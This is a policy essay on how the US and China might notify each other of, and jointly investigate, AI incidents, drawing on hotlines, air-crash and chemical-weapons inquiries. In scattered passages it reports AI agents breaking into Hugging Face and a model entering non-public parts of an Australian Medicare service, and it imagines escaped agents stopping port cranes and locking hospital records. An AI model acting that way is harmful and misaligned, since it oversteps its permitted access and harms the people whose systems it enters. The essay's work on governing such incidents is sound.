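Britain and Russia settled a dangerous dispute in four months. In October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The two governments agreed to an inquiry by five admirals, one each from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria-Hungary. In February 1905, the commission found that no torpedo boats had been there and that the Russian commander had no justification for opening fire, but added that this did not discredit his ability or humanity. Russia paid about £65,000, and two years later the two countries signed an agreement on their disputes in Asia.

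Russia had a seat on the Dogger Bank commission, which lowered the risk of a hostile finding, and the wording of the findings reduced the blame by sparing Russia's admiral. A seat alone is not enough to make a government accept the findings, as Russia's response to the MH17 technical inquiry shows. Giving the accused government a seat can also make the accuser trust the investigation less. The Dogger Bank commission avoided the deadlock an evenly split panel can produce because three of its five members came from neither side.

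After a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people, the United States behaved much like Russia in 1905. Within hours it admitted firing. It cooperated with ICAO's investigators, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the families without admitting liability. It could accept a finding of mistaken identity. Iran continued to doubt that the attack was a mistake, as China doubted the American explanation for the Belgrade bombing.

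Iran made a similar admission in January 2020, after denying for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people on board. It said its air defences had mistaken the plane for a missile. By then, the wreckage, videos of the strike and foreign intelligence had made the denial hard to sustain. A government that admits what happened can still dispute responsibility for years. Four countries that lost citizens still reject Iran's account of how it happened, and in April 2025 Iran, too, took an ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice (ICJ, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025).

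A finding's wording seems to matter more than the strength of the evidence. The governments that accepted findings did so when they could call the event a mistake or blame their predecessors for it. The MH17 evidence is far stronger than what the admirals had in 1905, yet Russia rejects it because it implicates the present government in a war it is still fighting. Strong evidence does more to persuade third countries than the accused government. It persuaded the ICAO Council to find against Russia, while the weaker public case over the *Cheonan* left the Security Council unable to name an attacker.

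Early access to evidence does more to improve an investigation's findings than to make governments accept them. ICAO could not explain the Korean airliner's route until it had the flight recorders, and the MH17 investigators had to wait months to recover much of the wreckage because it lay in a war zone. But the Soviet Union would probably have rejected a correct explanation in 1983 as firmly as it rejected the uncertain one.

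Famous disputes also make inquiries look less successful than they are. Air accident investigators from several countries routinely work together, and most of their reports cause no diplomatic quarrel because nobody suspects a government of an attack. Many AI incidents could be equally uncontroversial. OpenAI's agents broke into an American company by accident. A similar accident in China might be no harder to explain than a faulty aircraft part if specialists reached the evidence before politicians made accusations.

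The port attack would be a harder case. Investigators might report that the Chengdu company's account ran the agent but that they found no proof the government had ordered the attack. Beijing could accept that finding, prosecute the company and stay in the talks, even if a ministry had given the order. Washington would then have to decide whether to publish the intercepted call.

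## Hotlines and incident notification

Investigators might need months to explain the port attack, but Washington would want to reach somebody in Beijing within hours. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is for that first message. It appears to be a notification channel, which lets one side quickly tell the other that an incident has happened without having to explain it or accept blame.

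### What the two governments have settled

After meeting He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). He announced the idea before Beijing did. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The negotiators had kept chip export controls out of the talks.

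On 24 September a *New York Times* reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether China had agreed to a hotline. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to what China had already published and to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). China confirmed the channel two days later in its list of summit outcomes. Guo may have been cautious before the summit, but his answer also suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which led the Chinese team in Geneva in 2024, doesn't run this channel.

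Another reporter suggested to Guo on 28 September that the arrangement reflected American ideas more than China's preference for broad international rules. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue.

Bessent gave the fullest American description in his 10 November speech. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he said each government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

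If the negotiators keep to that wording, the channel will cover fewer incidents than it seems to. It would apply if an American lab's agent escaped and broke into a company in Hangzhou. But the agent in the port attack runs on a Chinese model, so the warning would have to come from Beijing, which might know less about the attack than the port's engineers do.

| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
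|---|---|
| Which incidents? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined; Bessent spoke of serious ones involving the sender's models |
| How serious? | No threshold |
| Who sends and answers? | No office named |
| How quickly? | "Swiftly", with no deadline |
| What follows an alert? | Nothing announced |

EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not publicly resolve these questions. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, which goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention the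 incident channel. In the same interview Bessent, the American official in charge of the dialogue, was already making public accusations, speaking of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

### How existing lines work

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Ruhl notes that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger and could only hope that he went straight to the telegraph office. A second agreement, in 1971, required each side to inform the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might explode and which could lead to war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, a government did not need to know the cause before sending a message.

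The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. A call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. That may be acceptable for a planned conversation between ministers. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about three days in July 2026, so a call requested at the start would have taken place near the end of the attack.

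The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, and opened one in each capital the following year. Duty officers send written notifications in agreed formats at any hour, mostly about routine matters such as missile tests and movements of weapons. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023. The officer who receives a notification has to log it, translate it and pass it on, without deciding whether a president should get on the telephone.

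Some of this traffic continued after the wider relationship broke down. When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notifications the treaty required but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Each side had a strong interest in not mistaking a test for an attack.

The United States has also used the centres to make at least one accusation. Washington and Moscow agreed in 2013 to use them for cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the coming presidential election. The warning did not settle the dispute, but neither government closed the centres over it.

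The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement set rules for American and Soviet naval officers, whose ships had been harassing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. It banned practices such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships and gave crews signals for announcing their manoeuvres. The two navies reported incidents through their attachés and discussed them at a yearly meeting, where officers could argue over a collision without a public verdict. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner.

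Since 1998, China and the United States have held maritime talks similar to the American–Soviet ones, but China cancelled a round after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the format alone evidently doesn't protect such meetings. The American and Soviet navies both wanted their talks because their own crews were at risk. AI has no close equivalent to these navies, because companies operate most of the systems and the officials who would discuss an incident may never have seen the records.

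### Two designs for an AI line

In 2024 Ruhl proposed a hotline for both civilian and military AI, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines. He based the proposal on the 1971 accidents agreement. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, and Washington needs to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, a third country's AI system begins buying assets and probing infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington have minutes to respond.

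Ruhl also suggested giving notice of large training runs and new military AI systems before anything goes wrong. He pointed out that American companies already had to report large training runs to their own government, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the order that required this. A later order in 2026 strengthened federal oversight of frontier models. Even if the US government collects such information again, it may not want to share it with its main competitor.

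Others have preferred the 1972 agreement as a model. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" for military systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the 1972 agreement as an example for the two countries. Such agreements are confidence-building measures, which are often voluntary and make rivals' actions easier to interpret, lowering the risk of misjudgement. Rules like those of 1972 suit drones and warships better than a downloadable model on a rented server, because drones and warships usually belong to an identifiable armed force.

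Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a narrower channel, a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would be used only to share technical facts about incidents and would impose no enforceable commitments. The agencies would hold regular exchanges between emergencies to keep the line working. Karson and Koh would exclude the armed forces because military contacts are especially likely to stop when relations worsen.

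Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The State Department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, which has a diplomat as director and a serving officer as deputy. An AI version could replace the officer with a specialist from the standards centre. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees security assessments of AI models before release. Karson and Koh wrote this after the May summit in Beijing, before it became clear that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue. Their staffing plan could still work under a Treasury-led dialogue, but the Treasury would have to let technical staff send messages without waiting for trade negotiators.

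Their threshold is high. An incident would have to endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. The port attack would meet it, but the Hugging Face break-in and another incident that OpenAI disclosed probably would not. In the latter, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

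Most known AI incidents would therefore fall below the threshold, and the emergency line might go unused for years. The regular exchanges could deal with these smaller cases. Staff in both governments would learn to describe an escaped agent in terms the other side understands, and neither government would have much to lose by admitting that a test had gone wrong.

### Leaving out blame

Karson and Koh's most important design choice is to exclude attribution. The channel would cover risks the two countries share, such as malfunctions, criminal misuse and theft by third parties. Governments would handle "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere. The people using the channel would therefore not have to defend their governments, and Beijing would have less reason to treat every alert as an accusation against China.

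However, the sender often can't know at first which kind of incident it faces. Hugging Face spent a week without knowing whose agents had attacked it. In the port case, Washington might know after two hours that an AI agent had stopped the cranes, after a day that the agent used a Chinese model, and only on the third day, or never, that a company in Chengdu had run it. The word "clearly" allows Washington to send the first alert. But if Washington stopped sending information once it blamed the ministry, the line would go unused during the most dangerous part of the dispute.

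Either government could also take the other's silence about an incident as an accusation. If Washington regularly reported accidents and crimes but said nothing about a conspicuous attack on a port, Beijing would conclude that Washington suspected China, without hearing the evidence. The more reliably the two sides reported other incidents, the more confidently each could draw that conclusion from the other's silence.

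A better rule would cover every serious incident, including those one side blames on the other, but keep statements about blame out of the messages. Each alert would describe the affected systems, the time of the incident, the traces the recipient needs to recognise and the help requested. Technical staff would keep sending updates after their leaders began accusing each other, just as the nuclear centres sent missile notices during worse disputes. International health law similarly requires governments to report unusual outbreaks to WHO, whatever their origin. That obligation did not make China open its laboratories, so the rule for AI incidents would help only with initial reporting.

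Sending an alert to a suspect still carries a risk. Let *q* be the victim's estimate of the probability that the recipient is behind the attack. If the recipient is innocent, an alert brings a benefit *B*, perhaps because Chinese officials shut down the servers the agent is using. If the recipient is guilty, the alert causes a loss *L*, because the attacker learns what the victim has found. Sending it makes sense when (1 − *q*)*B* > *qL*, or

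*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

With invented values, sending detailed logs might bring a benefit of 1 and risk a loss of 3, so the victim should send them only if it puts *q*, the probability that China is guilty, below 25%. A bare notice might bring half the benefit and risk a loss of only 0.1, which raises the limit to about 83%. A government that was 60% sure of Chinese guilt would then send the notice and withhold the logs. The channel would work better if its rules let officials send a short message first and decide later whether to share evidence.

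The accused government could abuse such a rule. If it had ordered the attack, it could still report that one of its companies had lost control of an agent, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so. Washington would have to judge the claim by the details that came with it, such as the address of the controlling server or a working way to stop the agent. Those details would limit the damage even if the claim were false.

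### Unanswered calls, bargaining and exposed weaknesses

Beijing left American calls unanswered after the Belgrade bombing and the Hainan collision. Sceptics can cite this record against hotlines, but Ruhl considers it a stronger reason to build the habit of using them, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. That habit took years to form, and both sides feared nuclear war. Karson and Koh's proposal for routine exchanges is more practical because it gives American and Chinese officials a reason to staff the line when there is no crisis.

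Written messages would also help. A leader who takes a rival's call may seem to be conceding something, as Jiang Zemin may have feared after the Belgrade bombing, but a duty officer can receive a technical notice without making a public concession. Chinese leaders could still order the officer not to reply, but they would have the information, and Washington would know that the notice had arrived.

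Bargaining is the more serious risk. Karson and Koh acknowledge that China may demand concessions for taking part, as it has for earlier arrangements, but they argue that neither government will use the channel as leverage if both see similar danger. They see signs that the two governments are coming to do so. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier risks, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

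Both governments may well have agreed to a channel because they face a shared danger, but that doesn't guarantee that they will keep it open. China suspended climate talks in 2022 even though both countries had reason to fear climate change. The AI dialogue is also part of trade negotiations, where each side is used to exchanging concessions. The two governments could reduce the risk by agreeing to keep the incident line open when other talks stop, although either could break that promise.

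An alert can also expose weaknesses, since it may reveal which systems an attacker entered, how long the victim took to notice or what an unreleased model can do. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but he warns that distrust could hinder even those. Under a voluntary system, the sender can leave out any details it wants or not report an embarrassing incident at all, and the recipient would have no way to tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened.

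Sometimes a government may not know about an incident in its own country. Karson and Koh concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. An American official can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent that its developer has not noticed or reported. By its own account, OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with an attack that had ended a week earlier. A hotline between the capitals would have saved very little of that time. Both governments would gain more from requiring their companies to report such events promptly, which neither needs the other's consent to do.

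### A test in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, in tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there long before any AI model found them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Three US agencies had referred to the discoveries on 2 December without naming the companies. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

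The companies said they had promptly informed the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention China. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also mentions only the US government being informed. According to The Record, the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. No public evidence shows that Washington told Beijing before the announcements, through the new channel or any other, though a confidential message might have stayed secret. Nobody has shown that the new channel was working by then.

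Under the definitions proposed so far, Washington probably had nothing to report. Karson and Koh define an incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system. In this case the models did what their testers had asked and nobody is known to have attacked anything, but operators around the world now have to replace software quickly. A channel designed for escaped models and cyberattacks can therefore fail to cover a discovery that affects both countries.

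Chinese systems may well be among those at risk. *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be affected. China's national standard for digital signatures, SM2, uses elliptic curves. But Prince gave this advice as a precaution and did not identify the broken methods.

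Washington had good reasons not to give details. Even a hint about the kind of mathematics involved might help Chinese researchers find the same weakness before American networks had replaced the affected methods. American intelligence agencies might also want to use the weakness against foreign systems. Telling Beijing a few hours early that an announcement was coming, and which newer standards were unaffected, would have revealed much less. It would have given Chinese operators little extra time, but it would have been a low-risk first use of the channel.

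China was also using AI to discover security flaws. On 30 November researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount*, 2026). The Chinese article that quotes Prince reports that the developer MiniMax has used an unreleased model to find unknown flaws and turn theoretical attacks into ones that take seconds or minutes. Either government could therefore be the next to hold dangerous knowledge, which gives both a reason to agree on a rule for such discoveries.

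A later break-in could also turn this silence into a dispute. Suppose somebody forges digital signatures in spring 2027 and empties accounts at a Chinese bank. Beijing would remember that two American companies and the US government had known of weaknesses in widely used cryptography for months. Criminals or another country's researchers might have found the same flaw independently, but Washington would have difficulty showing this because the methods had been withheld. An early notice would at least have put the two technical teams in contact before either had a reason to accuse the other, though it would not have cleared the United States.

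## Fact-finding agreed before an incident

Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing within hours that an AI agent had stopped the cranes at an American port. The two governments would still have to agree on who may examine the logs, who chooses the tests and what the investigators may publish. WHO and China settled such terms for the Wuhan study only after suspicion had fallen on China. Joint fact-finding is an inquiry whose members, methods and access to evidence both sides accept. It should be easier to arrange before an incident, while neither side knows who the next suspect will be. Countries have tried agreeing on such terms in advance in aviation and arms control, with mixed results.

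### Crash investigations without blame

Countries investigate air crashes under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. Under the annex, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. It may not apportion blame or liability, and any court case has to run separately.

The country where the crash happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Representatives may visit the site, see all relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must share everything they know and keep the findings confidential until the lead country agrees to release them.

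The lead country sends its draft to the others, which normally have 30 days to comment. It then either changes the text or, if a commenting country prefers, appends that country's comments on technical points they could not agree on. No participant can therefore block the report. In Wuhan, by contrast, the two halves of the team had to argue until they agreed on every rating.

Much of this work is routine. Britain's air accident branch sends people to about 50–100 foreign investigations a year, according to AAIB (2025). The United States and China worked together under these rules after a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The aircraft and engines were American, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part. Bloomberg reported that the NTSB team could start work without quarantine, although the WHO's experts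 had spent two weeks in it a year earlier. American investigators extracted the flight data in their own laboratory.

The investigators were still in touch two years later, after China had suspended or cancelled eight kinds of talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an online copy of NTSB records, includes emails from March 2024 in which Captain Lin Hang, who headed China's accident investigation division, thanked the American team for its "great support". Lin's American counterpart, Sathya Silva, wrote to warn of a legal conflict. Annex 13 forbids participants from publishing anything without the lead country's consent, but US law requires the NTSB to release its records two years after a foreign accident, or sooner if the final report comes out.

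China has never published that report. Its regulator cited "potential risks to national security and social stability", according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. On 1 May 2026 the NTSB released its own analysis after a public records request. The data suggest, but don't prove, that somebody deliberately cut the fuel to both engines, according to the Associated Press report *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle*. Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead two weeks later.

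So the two countries' specialists could work together while relations were bad, at least when neither government suspected the other. But the agreed rules did not get the findings published, even though the embarrassment for China was purely domestic. American law also overrode the promise of confidentiality. An AI protocol would need matching changes in both countries' laws, or at least a frank list of the laws that would override it.

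Annex 13 works worst in the cases that most resemble a disputed AI incident. Only 48% of accidents since 2018 have a published final report, according to an airline industry figure in CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that suspected hostile acts and crashes in conflict zones account for a disproportionate share of the missing reports. In March 2026 ICAO responded with guidance that countries with a conflict of interest may hand the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. The changes apply from November 2028, and countries can still decline to invite observers.

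### Separate mandates in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them, set up a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in April 2014. The mission determines whether somebody used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but its mandate excludes identifying who did. Syria accepted the mission and agreed its terms of reference (OPCW, 2024). The investigators split their samples between independent laboratories, so no single laboratory decides the result. By the OPCW's count, the mission has examined 74 alleged attacks and found that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20.

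In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a second body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify the attackers. Russia, Syria's ally, voted for it. The UN fact sheet *OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018) gives the mechanism's last two findings, from 26 October 2017. The mechanism held the Islamic State group responsible for a mustard gas attack in 2016 and the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

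Russia had vetoed an extension of the mechanism in October, two days before those findings came out. It cast two more vetoes in November, the last against a Japanese proposal to extend it by 30 days, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. China abstained on the October vote and on the Japanese proposal. The mechanism closed on 17 November 2017, but the Fact-Finding Mission kept working.

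The fact-finding mission rested on the authority of the OPCW's director-general, so Russia could not veto it. That probably mattered at least as much to the mission's survival as the fact that it did not assign blame. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation name those responsible. The resulting team, which Russia also could not veto, started in 2019 and went on to blame Syria for attacks in 2017.

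That is a problem for a protocol between two governments, because either can stop cooperating at any time. But negotiators can avoid the mechanism's other weakness. Its mandate expired every year, so Russia could end it by refusing to renew it. An AI protocol should need no renewal, and a government that leaves should have to give perhaps six months' notice and finish any inquiry already open.

China's objections in The Hague were mostly about attribution and voting. In *Chinese Delegation's Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020), its diplomats complained that "dialogue is replaced by voting" and that some members were turning the OPCW into a tool against others. They also called for impartial, fact-based investigation of any alleged use of chemical weapons. Beijing might therefore accept an inquiry that establishes facts without assigning blame, although its refusal to admit a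 second team to Wuhan suggests that it would scrutinize the terms of access.

### A roster without a standing body

The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks under a mechanism that the General Assembly set up in 1987. Any member state can ask for an inquiry if its evidence is convincing enough, and the Security Council has no say, according to PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute. The mechanism relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance, rather than a permanent team of investigators. The roster listed 660 qualified experts in December 2025, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The General Assembly endorsed the working procedures in 1990, long before most of the allegations they might apply to.

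China has nominated experts and a laboratory to the UN mechanism. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says inquiries should cover only alleged use by states, proceed in the least intrusive way and protect the interests of the country under investigation. If the UN limited inquiries to use by states, the mechanism would not cover a terrorist group that released an AI-designed virus. It already excludes accidental laboratory escapes and cyberattacks.

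The two governments could compile a roster of experts on AI incidents at little cost and without deciding anything about blame. Like the UN's experts, those on the roster would still need consent to enter the other country's laboratories and data centres.

In 2017 the American research organisation RAND published *Stateless Attribution*, which proposed a consortium of technical experts from companies and universities, with no government representatives, to investigate major cyberattacks at victims' request and publish its methods and findings. Such a group could name a culprit without speaking for a state. But it would depend on evidence that victims and companies volunteered, and it could not oblige a Chinese cloud company to keep a log or an American developer to admit a theft. Beijing might also see it as an American project if most of the companies were American.

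### What recent AI proposals leave out

Several publications from 2025 and 2026 address related questions, but not fact-finding agreed before an incident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals agree on a common definition of an AI incident, so that their domestic monitoring systems are compatible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI-controlled machines, calls for investigation procedures that can trace an event across borders to whoever made the model, built the hardware or modified either. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) draws on Annex 13 and other fields to work out when an incident should become an international matter. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats cross-border joint investigations only as one sign of good governance.

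None of them sets rules for an inquiry between governments that suspect each other. Karson and Koh's plan comes closest, but it excludes attacks that one side clearly attributes to the other's government. A protocol for disputed incidents would have to be assembled from older arrangements.

### The parts of a US–China protocol

| Part | Possible rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Either government may open an inquiry without naming a suspect | UN Secretary-General's mechanism |
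| Logs | Companies in both countries freeze them within 24 hours | Annex 13 |
| Members | Two Americans, two Chinese, three from elsewhere, one of whom chairs | Dogger Bank commission |
| Methods | Tests and thresholds fixed in advance; two laboratories work separately | OPCW sampling |
| Report | Facts about the event, the model and the machines, with no culprit | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission |
| Disagreement | Technical dissents in an appendix, no veto | Annex 13 |
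| Other talks | Continue until 30 days after the report | None of the four |

The definition of an AI incident would determine when an inquiry could begin. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several existing definitions, which would produce very different protocols. The AI Incident Database includes "alleged" harm and near misses, which would let a government open an inquiry before it had proof. Another definition requires the event to become public, so a secret theft of model weights would not count until it was revealed. A broad definition would also overwhelm investigators. One repository counted 370 incidents in 2025, or about one a day, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

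The two governments could agree to open an inquiry only when somebody has died, an essential service has been down for a day, or a developer has found its unreleased model weights outside its control. An outsider could still stage an incident to cause trouble. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises this danger for treaties that would loosen or tighten in response to AI incidents. The danger is smaller for a fact-finding protocol, because a staged incident would only start an inquiry, which might reveal the staging.

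**Logs.** Preserving the logs comes first because it can't wait until the two sides trust each other. Under Annex 13, an interested country can ask for the wreckage to remain undisturbed until its representative arrives. The AI equivalent would be an order to stop automatically deleting specified records. Each company would also give the chair a cryptographic fingerprint of those records. The records would stay where they were, so a Chinese company could comply without transferring data abroad, which China's Data Security Law restricts.

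After an air crash, the countries where the crash happened, where the aircraft was built and where its operator is based all have rights in the investigation. In the port attack, the harm occurred in the United States and the model was built in China, but the operator's identity is disputed. Rights in an AI investigation should therefore depend on facts that nobody contests, including where the rented servers are. A third country that hosts the servers or suffers the damage would become a member for that case.

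The governments would agree on a roster of inquiry members before any incident, and each could strike a fixed number of names from the other's list. The chair would also come from the roster, in an order set in advance, so that neither side could delay an inquiry by rejecting one chair after another. Singapore or Switzerland might be neutral enough to supply the chair, but even a chair from there would be open to pressure if they needed an American visa or their employer sold to China.

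Specialists from both sides would agree beforehand on the test for shared weights and its threshold, to avoid a dispute like the one over Huawei's Pangu model. Two laboratories, one chosen by each side, would then run the test separately and give the chair their results before seeing each other's. The chair could add a few decoy samples with known answers to catch a careless or dishonest laboratory.

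The two governments would have to bind developers and cloud companies by domestic law. At a minimum, companies would have to keep, for a year, records of who opened the weight files, freeze logs on request and supply an engineer who can explain them. Under Annex 13, the international standard for investigating air accidents, manufacturers take part as advisers to a government's representative, so they can contribute to an inquiry but don't decide its findings. Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements and investigators' analysis outside the inquiry. Without similar protection, a developer's lawyers would tell its engineers to say as little as possible.

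The investigators would report what happened, which model was involved, and which machines and accounts it used, but not which government ordered or tolerated the act. Each finding could carry a confidence label, and experts who disagreed could add signed technical dissents. If the account belongs to a ministry's contractor, readers will draw their own conclusions, but a government can still accept a report of technical facts more easily than one that finds it responsible.

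### Checking records without handing them over

Rivals would want to compare records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, without showing each other files that may contain customers' data or reveal how a network is built.

Swapping fingerprints of the entries isn't enough. There are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older kind, and a computer can fingerprint all of them in minutes and look up the answers. A method called private set intersection avoids this:

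1. The two companies agree on a large prime number *p* and a function *H* that turns any entry into a number. All later arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by *p*.
2. The American company picks a secret number *a*, the Chinese company a secret number *b*.
3. For each entry *x* on its list, the American company sends *H*(*x*)ᵃ. The Chinese company raises that to the power *b*.
4. The Chinese company sends *H*(*y*)ᵇ for each of its own entries *y*, and the American company raises it to the power *a*.

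Because

(*H*(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (*H*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ,

an entry on both lists ends up as the same number twice. The companies learn which entries match and how long the lists are. Without the other side's secret number, neither can test guesses about the rest.

The method works only if both companies submit honest lists. A company could leave out incriminating entries, or add guesses to find out what the other knows. Both should therefore first deposit fingerprints of their full logs with the chair for spot checks, although a fingerprint can't reveal entries deleted before the freeze. The version above also relies on a mathematical problem closely related to the one behind elliptic-curve cryptography. After the 5 December announcement of weaknesses in widely used methods, the two sides would be wise to use a newer version.

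Weights need a different arrangement. The owner could bring them to a secure room in the chair's country, load them on a computer with no network connection, run the agreed test program and let only the result leave the room. Both delegations would inspect the program and the machine beforehand. The protocol would probably work better if it excluded intelligence. If one delegation showed a secret file only to the chair, the other would soon accuse the chair of bias.

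### An invented case: hospitals in Chile

In this invented case, an AI agent locks the records of 11 hospitals in Chile. Two patients die after delays in treatment. The agent runs on an unreleased model whose American developer did not know anyone had copied the weights. The United States and China have adopted the protocol above, and a round of their AI talks is due on day 40.

| Time | What the protocol requires | Where it could stall |
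|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Chile starts recovery and saves its logs | Hospitals wipe machines to get them working |
| Hour 10 | Chile traces the agent to servers in Guangzhou and asks both governments for help | Chile isn't a party and may not know whom to ask |
| Hour 20 | The developer recognises its model and tells Washington | Its lawyers advise silence |
| Hour 24 | Washington opens an inquiry; companies freeze their logs | The cloud company waits for approval from Beijing |
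| Day 3 | Both governments issue the prepared statement | An American official tells a newspaper that China did it |
| Day 6 | The team meets, with an extra seat for Chile | A dispute over the chair |
| Day 15 | Two laboratories compare the weights | The developer refuses to move its weights abroad |
| Day 25 | The companies match their records | The theft is older than the logs |
| Day 30 | The team publishes the established facts | A delegation leaks its own version first |
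| Day 40 | The AI talks take place | Either government stays away |
| Day 60 | Final report, with dissents | The findings point to one side |

The first serious delay could come from the American side, because the developer has good reason to check for days before admitting that somebody stole its most valuable secret and that two people are dead. If it waits until day 4, the Guangzhou servers may have been running the whole time, and the renter may have erased them.

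The leak on day 3 is the most dangerous moment for the talks. Washington has promised not to name a suspect, but no protocol binds an anonymous official or a senator. Beijing could reasonably ask whether the promise still holds. The White House would have to keep repeating the prepared statement while its critics demanded to know why it was protecting China. Because people had died, sticking to the statement would get harder each day.

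By day 25 the team has matched an account on the Guangzhou servers to one that a contractor used at the developer's data centre in Texas. The contractor's account was active in March, when the weights probably left, but it is now September and the developer kept its network records for only 90 days. A duty to keep them for a year would have preserved the records from March.

In their final report, the experts might conclude that the model was the developer's, that it ran on servers in Guangzhou, and that a company registered in Dubai had rented the servers using a stolen identity. They might be unable to determine who copied the weights or who directed the agent. An American and a Chinese expert might each add a dissent, and both may be right. The American notes that a known Chinese hacking group once used the same servers, and the Chinese expert argues that the contractor's account points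 to an insider in Texas.

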